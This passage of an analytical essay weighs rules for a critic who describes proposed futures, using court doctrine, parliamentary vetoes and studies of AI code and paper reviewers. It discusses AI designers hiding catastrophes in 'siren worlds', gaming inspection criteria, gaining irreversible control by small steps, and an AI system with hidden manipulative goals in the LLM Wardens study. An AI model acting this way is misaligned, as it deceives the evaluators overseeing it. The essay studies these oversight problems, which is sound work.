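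Rule 106 adds evidence instead of removing it. If one side presents part of a statement, the other can insist that the jury immediately hear any other part, or any other statement, that fairness requires. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the husband of a navy instructor who had died in a plane crash sued the manufacturer. He had written a long letter arguing that the engine had lost power. The manufacturer's lawyers questioned him about passages that seemed to support their theory of pilot error, and the trial judge stopped his own lawyer from asking about the letter's main conclusion. The Supreme Court held that this had given the jury a distorted picture, though it relied on general rules about relevance and didn't need Rule 106.

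A completeness rule such as Rule 106 works well for a letter because a letter has a limited amount of text, so the other side can supply whatever was left out. Similarly, if the critic quotes half a sentence from a report on the safer future, the advocate can supply the other half. But each of the critic's stories about that future is already complete. The evaluator still lacks the murder rate, and Rule 106 would help only if somebody had put that rate in a statement that fairness required the evaluator to hear alongside the stories.

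### Half-truths and silence

Investment law deals with a similar problem, but it mainly restrains advocates, in this case companies that want people's money or votes. A company can't mention every fact about itself, so courts need a test for which ones matter. Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think disclosing it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

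In that case, National Industries wanted to take over TSC. The document sent to shareholders didn't mention that National's president was also the chairman of TSC's board. The Supreme Court refused to treat this omission as automatically material, because the document already disclosed that National owned 34% of TSC and had nominated half of its directors. The Court also warned that too low a standard would encourage companies to bury shareholders in trivial information. It later thought much the same had happened under NEPA.

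Whether a fact is material depends on what people have already heard. An evaluator learns from the first murder story that the safer future contains murders. The 500th story adds very little, but learning the murder rate would change the evaluator's view of that future a great deal. For events that may never happen, courts following *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) balance an event's probability against its size, a test that suits a critic who has only forecasts.

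A fact can be material without anyone having a duty to reveal it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors sued a company that stored fuel oil. An international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel threatened demand for one of its main products, and the company had not discussed this in its public filings. When it announced a fall in business, its share price dropped about 41%. The investors argued that regulations required the company to report the threat and that its silence was therefore fraud.

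The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The fraud rule the investors relied on forbids false statements and half-truths, which are true statements that mislead by omitting an important qualification. It doesn't cover pure omissions, in which a speaker says nothing on a subject and the silence has no particular meaning. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, but not if he says nothing. The Court didn't decide whether Macquarie's silence had made any of its statements misleading, and a government regulator can still pursue companies for leaving out information they have to report.

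A half-truth rule would cover the critic's misleading remark that thousands of people are murdered in the safer future every year. It wouldn't cover a critic who never mentions that the future has ended hunger, unless something else the critic said made that silence misleading. The rule would therefore prevent some false impressions about the facts a critic discusses, but the critic could still choose the subjects.

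### Objections without a veto

Opponents can delay an American railway or a Catholic canonisation, but approvals continue because someone has the authority to accept that an objection is true and approve the proposal anyway. The transport board listed the railway's significant harms and decided that the benefits outweighed them. Popes canonised people whose faults the promoter had described in detail.

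By contrast, the parliament of Poland and Lithuania let a single deputy end a session and cancel everything it had passed, without giving a good reason. Deputies first used this power in 1652. Under Augustus III, who ruled from 1733 to 1763, only one parliament passed any laws. The rule wasn't the only cause of the paralysis, since foreign powers bribed deputies to use the veto, but it meant they needed to bribe only one. Similarly, the worst-account rule requires a critic to find only one description.

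Authority to overrule an objection helps only if the person who has it uses it well. Applying terms such as "reasonable", "substantially" and "material" takes judgment, and experienced judges disagree about them. An appeals court and the Supreme Court reached opposite conclusions about the same 3,600 pages on the Utah railway, and *Old Chief* would have been decided differently if one justice had switched votes.

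In a jury trial, the judge can also exclude a photograph under Rule 403 so that the jurors never see it. An evaluator working alone would lack this protection and would have to hear a murder story before deciding whether it was unfairly prejudicial.

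## Limits on the critic and what each would cost

One reply to the worry about damning descriptions is that the critic's free choice among all the true facts causes the problem. On this view, a suitably limited critic would still expose bad futures but could no longer get good ones rejected. Nobody seems to have tested such limits on descriptions of whole futures, but their effects are easy to work out in simple cases, and researchers have studied AI systems that criticise computer code and scientific papers.

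A useful limit should pass the safer future, with 10,000 murders a year compared with 800,000 today, and fail a siren world. We can construct a siren world from the future in the bell-curve model, which has 10,000 features with a mean of 1, by replacing one feature with a catastrophe worth −20,000. The catastrophe might be a sealed laboratory that keeps a huge number of conscious computer programs in constant pain. The other features add up to about 10,000, so this world is worth about −10,000.

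If the critic has no limits and finds the laboratory, the worst-account rule rejects both futures. If there is no critic, the evaluator will probably approve both.

### Saying how common a harm is

Suppose the critic must say how common each harm is, both today and in the proposed future. Every murder story then comes with both rates, so the evaluator can no longer conclude that murder is more common in the safer future. The evaluator would probably accept that future, unless they reject any society with murders or the stories influence them more than the rates do.

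The siren world is a harder case. The critic reveals the laboratory but must add that it is only one institution in 10,000, which makes the laboratory sound like a minor flaw. If the critic counted victims instead, it might report that most of the conscious beings in that world live in the laboratory. Both figures are accurate, so the duty needs a rule about what to count. Counting victims seems more sensible, but only if the evaluator accepts that computer programs can be victims.

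It would also help to know how many features the critic searched. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), a theoretical paper, finds that people learn less from a selective report when they can't verify how much data the reporter had. In the bell-curve model, a sceptical evaluator can infer the mean of 1 from the worst five features only if they know that the critic searched 10,000. An evaluator who thinks the critic searched only 100 adds 2.0 points instead of 3.5, puts the mean at −0.5 and rejects the future. Requiring the critic to state the size of the search would prevent that mistake and take one sentence.

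### A fixed length

Limiting the critic to five facts would rule out a day of murder stories. It would also remove much of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found in AI persuaders, which changed people's minds mainly by making more claims. But it wouldn't protect a trusting evaluator, who might reject a good future after a single bad fact.

The cap does little harm in the siren world, because the critic can describe the laboratory in a sentence, provided it recognises that the laboratory matters most. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about this. In the study, 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Three AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms of each paper, while the journals' human reviewers had no limit. On a significance scale from 0 to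 2, the AI reviewers' correct criticisms averaged 1.5 to 1.6, compared with 1.4 for those of the human reviewer the scientists thought best. The cap may explain part of the difference, since it forces a reviewer to drop small points, but the study didn't test the AI reviewers without it.

### Only facts that matter

A stricter limit would allow only facts that could change the decision of a well-informed evaluator. The evaluator has to be well-informed because almost any murder story could change the decision of somebody who has heard nothing else. A well-informed evaluator would approve the safer future despite its murders and reject the siren world because of the laboratory, so the limit gives the right result in both cases. But whoever applies it must already know what that evaluator would decide, which is what the hearing was meant to determine.

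Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a more practical test, which they used for an AI system that reviews code at OpenAI. They want comments for which this quantity is as large as possible:

P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm)

By this test, a comment that is true but trivial can be worse than silence. A murder story from the safer future is certainly true, but if the evaluator already knows the rates, it prevents no loss and takes time to hear. An uncertain warning can still be worth making. Suppose the critic is only 5% sure that the laboratory exists, and says so. If it does exist, keeping a present worth zero instead of approving the siren world avoids a loss of 10,000 points. If checking loses 100 points and a false alarm loses another 200, the warning is worth 500 −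 100 − 190, or 210 points, so the critic should give it. Somebody still has to supply these numbers, and the loss avoided depends on how bad the harm is.

### Kinds of harm named in advance

The evaluator could instead publish a list of the harms that count, such as murder, hunger, slavery and torture. This would stop a critic from condemning a future over its strange manners or lack of textbooks. But any sensible list includes murder, so a critic could still condemn the safer future for its murders unless the critic also had to state the rates.

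The list's main drawback is that a siren world can pass. If nobody thought to include suffering software, the critic couldn't mention the laboratory. A designer who knows the list can also avoid everything on it, just as Armstrong's AI treats the inspection criteria as a specification.

Research on scientific criticism suggests that such lists miss a lot. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) tested an AI system that looks for limitations not mentioned in papers, using a list of known limitations as the answer key. Of 100 criticisms that matched nothing on the list, 13 were factually wrong, 20 repeated something already acknowledged in the paper, and 67 were valid or plausibly valid. Many of those 67 were more specific than the entries on the list. In the study by Kim and colleagues, about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and the scientists judged 82%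 of those correct.

Adding "anything else that is equally bad" to the list would fill the gap, but then somebody has to decide what is equally bad.

### Objections that survive a reply

The advocate's figures refute the suggestion that the safer future is dangerous, but they can't refute the statement that 10,000 people a year are murdered there, because it is true. A rule that admits only objections that survive the advocate's reply must therefore cover both the critic's facts and the conclusion the critic wants the evaluator to draw from them.

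The objection to the siren world should survive, since the advocate can't honestly deny that the laboratory exists. The advocate could still argue that the programs running there aren't conscious, and the evaluator would have to judge that dispute. Some objections to good futures would survive too, such as the objection that most of today's languages would be lost.

The rule also works only if the evaluator checks what each side says. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, some AI judges checked less once a critic had spoken. In one pairing where the critic didn't help, the researchers reviewed a sample of the judge's correct verdicts. Without a critic, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of them, depending on the format. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%. An evaluator who did this would not be testing whether an objection survived.

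### What a random sample misses

With a representative sample, the critic no longer chooses the facts. Suppose the evaluator is shown 100 features drawn at random from the 10,000 in the good future. Their average will usually be within 0.2 of the true mean of 1, so the evaluator will almost always approve.

The safer future would also pass, although the evaluator would learn little about its murders from the sample. Among 100 randomly chosen people, the chance that somebody is murdered in a given year is about 1 in 10,000 in that future and 1 in 100 today, so both samples will usually contain no murders. The evaluator would have to hear about roughly 6,900 people living today to have an even chance of encountering a murder victim.

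Random sampling fails badly in siren worlds because the problems they hide are rare. Every feature is equally likely to be drawn, so a sample of 100 from this world's 10,000 features has a 1 in 100 chance of including the laboratory. For a 95% chance of finding it, the evaluator would have to hear roughly 9,500 features. A worse catastrophe would be no easier to find, because a feature worth −20 million is no more likely to be drawn than one worth −20,000. Sampling is good at revealing common problems. If 3% of the features were bad, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

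Sampling conscious beings instead of institutions would make the sample more likely to include the laboratory. If half of all conscious beings were in the laboratory, about half the sample would come from there. But this method requires a list of conscious beings, and a designer who wants to hide the laboratory would leave its programs off the list.

A better method uses the sample alongside the critic. The evaluator hears 100 random features and then the five worst that the critic can find, counting each random feature as representative of about a hundred others and each of the critic's features only once. For the good future, the evaluator estimates a total of about 10,000 from the random features and subtracts about 13 for the critic's five. For the siren world, the laboratory subtracts 20,000, which brings the total to about −10,000. The evaluator judges both futures correctly, and hearing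 the features takes less than two hours at a minute each.

The weighting is essential. Suppose the worst feature in an otherwise good future is worth −100, about 1% of the size of the positive total. An evaluator who gave all 105 features equal weight would get a slightly negative average and reject the future. The method also depends on the critic finding the laboratory and the evaluator understanding how bad it is.

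### Running the same critic on the present

The evaluator could leave the critic unrestricted but use its answers differently. For example, they could have the same critic also give the most damning account of the present, then choose whichever society has the less damning account. The present would then no longer be exempt from criticism.

In the bell-curve model with 10,000 features, the worst five average −2.5 in a future with a mean of 1 and −3.5 in a present with a mean of 0. Both fail if the passing score is zero, but comparing them correctly ranks the future above the present. The critic's selection lowers both scores by 3.5 points, so the gap between them is still 1 point, the same as the gap between the means.

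That cancellation requires the two societies to be equally large and equally varied. The table shows what happens when they aren't. It also gives the midpoint of the bracket, which is the average of the score after hearing the critic and the score after hearing the advocate.

| Society | Mean | Worst five | Best five | Midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present, 10,000 features | 0 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
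| Future, same size and spread | 1 | −2.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Future with a million features | 1 | −3.6 | 5.6 | 1 |
| Future with 1.5 times the spread | 1 | −4.3 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Future with a thicker bad tail | about 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

(The thicker bad tail follows the double exponential distribution.) Comparing worst accounts wrongly ranks the present above each of the last three futures. Even a future with 1.3 times the present's spread would rank below the present. A future that allows more ways of life could easily be that much more varied, so the comparison would still favour sameness.

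The evaluator's reactions can also change the result. People are used to traffic deaths and factory farms, but the harms of a new society may be unlike anything they know. In the model, an evaluator who feels unfamiliar harms about 40% more strongly than familiar ones will find the worst accounts of the present and the new society equally bad. If the difference is any larger, the evaluator will prefer the present.

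The comparison raises a simpler problem in the murder example. If the critic spends an eight-hour day on the safer future and another on the present, with five minutes for each story, the evaluator hears 96 stories about each. The two days will sound much the same, even though the present has 80 times as many victims. The model's comparison works because the worst features of a worse society are more severe. Murders in the two societies are equally severe and differ only in number, so the critic must also report how many there are. The safer future should then pass.

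The siren world should fail, because nothing in the model's present is as bad as the laboratory. The main drawback is the extra work of describing the present, although the critic, with records of the present but only forecasts of the future, might find more to say about the present.

### The midpoint of the bracket

As the table shows, taking the midpoint solves the problems of size and spread. Even when a larger future makes the critic's and the advocate's selections more extreme, they cancel, as they do for a trusting evaluator who hears both sides.

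They stop cancelling when the good and bad tails differ. In the table's last row, the thicker bad tail makes a good future look no better than the present. The same can happen if good features are harder to convey. If the evaluator feels only half their value, the midpoint of the equal-sized future falls just below zero. If the evaluator also halves the value of the present's good features, the present's midpoint falls to about −0.9, and the future still scores higher. But people know the present's good features from experience and may discount only the future's, which would leave the present with the higher score.

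The midpoint is riskier in the siren world. On a scale with no lower limit, the laboratory would pull the midpoint far below zero, but evaluators usually give marks on a limited scale. Suppose the siren world gets 0 out of 10 after the critic speaks and 10 after the advocate does, for a midpoint of 5. A dull but decent society might get 3 and 6, for a midpoint of 4.5. The evaluator would then prefer the siren world, because the scale has no mark low enough to reflect how much worse the laboratory is than ordinary failure. The designer could also raise the midpoint by making the siren world's best features more attractive, as in Armstrong's marketing worlds.

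### Majorities and small steps

One way to relax the worst-account rule is to require approval under most accurate descriptions instead of all of them. The safer future would pass easily if a neutral person wrote the descriptions, but the critic could produce a majority of damning descriptions by telling the same murder story in many ways, because nothing determines when two descriptions count as different.

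Even with neutral descriptions, the siren world would pass a majority rule, because most accurate descriptions of it don't mention the laboratory. The evaluator would approve it under those descriptions even after the critic had proved that the laboratory existed. Requiring approval under 95% of descriptions wouldn't change this. A majority rule gives up the main benefit of having a critic, which is that one sufficiently serious fact can decide the matter.

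Approving small, reversible steps instead of whole futures reduces the need for descriptions. A city of a million people has about 100 murders a year at the present rate and would have about one at the safer future's rate. If the safer future's policies can work in a single city, a one-year trial would show the difference clearly, and the critic's stories would matter much less.

Steps help with the siren world if building the laboratory is a separate step, small enough for the critic to examine completely. They don't help if the laboratory appears only after the last step, or if the trial's statistics leave out its programs. The designer could also use an apparently harmless step to gain enough control that nobody could reverse the next one.

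The critic would also have to judge every step. If a future takes 100 good steps and the critic wrongly blocks 5% of good steps, the chance that all 100 pass is about 0.6%. People could revise a blocked step and try again, but the delay would lead to deaths. Some good features may also be impossible to introduce in steps. For example, a country can't test a new currency or constitution by adopting a tenth of it.

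### What AI critics find and what they exaggerate

Most of these limits depend on the critic being able to find the laboratory and tell it apart from trivial problems. Early research showed a trade-off between these two abilities. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to hide bugs in code written by ChatGPT. They trained a model, CriticGPT, to critique code, and it caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did. But the more claims a critique contained, the more likely it was both to catch a bug and to include a trivial or invented one.

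Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments did somewhat better than the model alone. Their critiques were about as comprehensive and contained fewer trivial or invented problems. McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated flawless. When it objected, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that it had found a substantial problem. Without critiques, a second person lowered the rating enough to indicate a substantial problem only 6% of the time. A critic can thus reveal faults that an evaluator has missed, though most of CriticGPT's objections in this test did not reveal a substantial one.

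Trębacz and colleagues found that a newer model, trained to review code and given access to the entire codebase, caught more real bugs than an earlier model and raised fewer false alarms. Users could still choose to see many findings or only the most certain ones. The team chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs because developers stop using one that bothers them too often. At OpenAI, developers changed their code in response to about 53% of its comments. For checks used in training other models, the team instead tried to catch as many mistakes as possible.

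The trade-off also appears outside programming. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could spot incorrect citations in legal documents. None combined a low false-alarm rate with a high success rate on the hardest errors. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI system looked for mistakes in published AI papers. Researchers checked the 316 mistakes it flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 83%, but considered only about a third of the confirmed ones substantive. The system found just 60% of 90 mistakes the researchers had planted.

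AI critics are particularly prone to exaggerating small faults. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave each of 22,977 papers an AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of authors and reviewers with 5,834 responses. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points better than human reviews at finding technical errors, but 0.38 points more likely to overemphasise minor issues. People chose whether to respond, so the sample may not be typical. Kim and colleagues also found that AI reviewers inflated minor issues, and that 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer.

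*PRISM* (2026), a test of AI peer reviewers, is more encouraging. The reviewers invented some flaws, but only minor ones. If that holds more widely, an evaluator could avoid most invented flaws by ignoring minor objections. But none of these reviewers had the critic's job of getting a proposal rejected, which would give them a reason to make minor flaws sound serious.

False alarms matter most when siren worlds are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 proposed futures are siren worlds, and that a critic convincingly condemns 80% of those and 10% of the good futures. It will condemn 8 siren worlds and 99 good futures. An evaluator who always followed the critic would gain overall only if approving a siren world were more than about 12 times as bad as refusing a good future. If the critic condemned only 1% of good futures, that threshold would fall to about 1.2 times.

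Adding more AI critics may not help much. Kim and colleagues found that the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by about 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Several AI critics could therefore all overlook the same laboratory, and a human critic might add more than another AI.

### Warning the evaluator

Another possibility is to leave the critic alone and help the listener. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 people making decisions such as whom to hire and which fund to invest in. Participants discussed each decision with an AI system, which sometimes had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. For half of the participants, a second AI system, the warden, read the conversation and sent them private warnings when it suspected manipulation, but it couldn't block anything.

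The warden reduced the manipulative system's success rate from 65% to 30%, even though the warden was the weaker model. It also reduced honest systems' success at helping people reach the right decision by about 9 percentage points.

Some of that cost came from a mistake much like the one in the worst-account rule. Participants in the investment task were supposed to maximise their returns, but some were already inclined to minimise the worst possible loss, and the warden strengthened that inclination. It also treated honest advice about expected returns as possible manipulation. Such a warden might warn the evaluator about the advocate's murder rates as well as the critic's murder stories.

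In a hearing about the safer future, a warden could point out that the critic hasn't said how common murder is. In the siren world, it could point out that the advocate hasn't answered the question about the laboratory. It could do both without knowing whether either future is good. But the manipulators in this experiment hid their goals, whereas an evaluator knows that the critic wants a rejection, so a warning may add less. Wachowiak and colleagues also tried just telling AI systems playing the participants to be sceptical, which worked fairly well, although several wardens worked better.

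### Who decides what counts

Under each of these limits, somebody still has to decide which facts matter, what belongs on the list, what to count when stating how common a harm is, or what to draw the sample from. That person can shape the verdict by choosing which features of the future count. The AI system proposing the future already had this power, and the critic was supposed to check it. A second critic could watch the person who sets the limits, but then somebody would have to limit the second critic.

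People may also disagree more about what matters than about what is true. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms. The two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 86% of the time, but on how significant it was only 60% of the time. Part of this gap arises because significance was rated on three levels and correctness on two. Of the two statistics that adjust for chance agreement, one shows a large gap (0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance) and the other shows almost none (0.28 and 0.31). The evidence that significance is harder to judge is therefore suggestive at best. These raters were also specialists judging papers in their own fields, and people evaluating a whole society would have less in common.

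The objection is strongest against limits that remove information. If an official decides which facts matter and wrongly excludes the laboratory, the evaluator never hears about it. Checking a random sample of the excluded facts would probably miss a single important one among thousands.

Limits that add information are safer. The critic could still mention the laboratory if the rules required a statement of the murder rate, a description of the present, a random sample alongside the critic's choices, or a reply from the advocate. A badly designed requirement may give the evaluator a misleading figure, but the critic can point that out. These limits take time and attention, and an advocate could try to hide the laboratory among a thousand pages of reassuring statistics. A separate cap on each side's length would prevent that, provided the critic could always use its allowance on whatever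 it considered worst.

The decisions also differ in how much judgement they take. Anyone can check whether the critic stated a murder rate, or whether a computer drew the sample at random, but deciding whether a fact is important enough to mention requires an opinion about what makes a society good. A second critic who only had to check the decisions that don't require such an opinion would have a far smaller task than the original critic, so the chain of critics need not go on forever.

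People could also settle the rules before anyone proposes a future, so nobody could adjust them to favour a particular one. A designer who knows the rules can plan around a fixed list of harms, but can't predict which features a random draw will pick. The evaluator could also keep some control by asking questions that neither side had chosen.

Under any of these arrangements, someone has to decide which beings matter morally before anyone can count victims, draw a sample or compare the future with the present. If the evaluator doesn't believe that software can suffer, the siren world will still pass, even if the critic describes the laboratory in full with accurate figures and the advocate doesn't reply.
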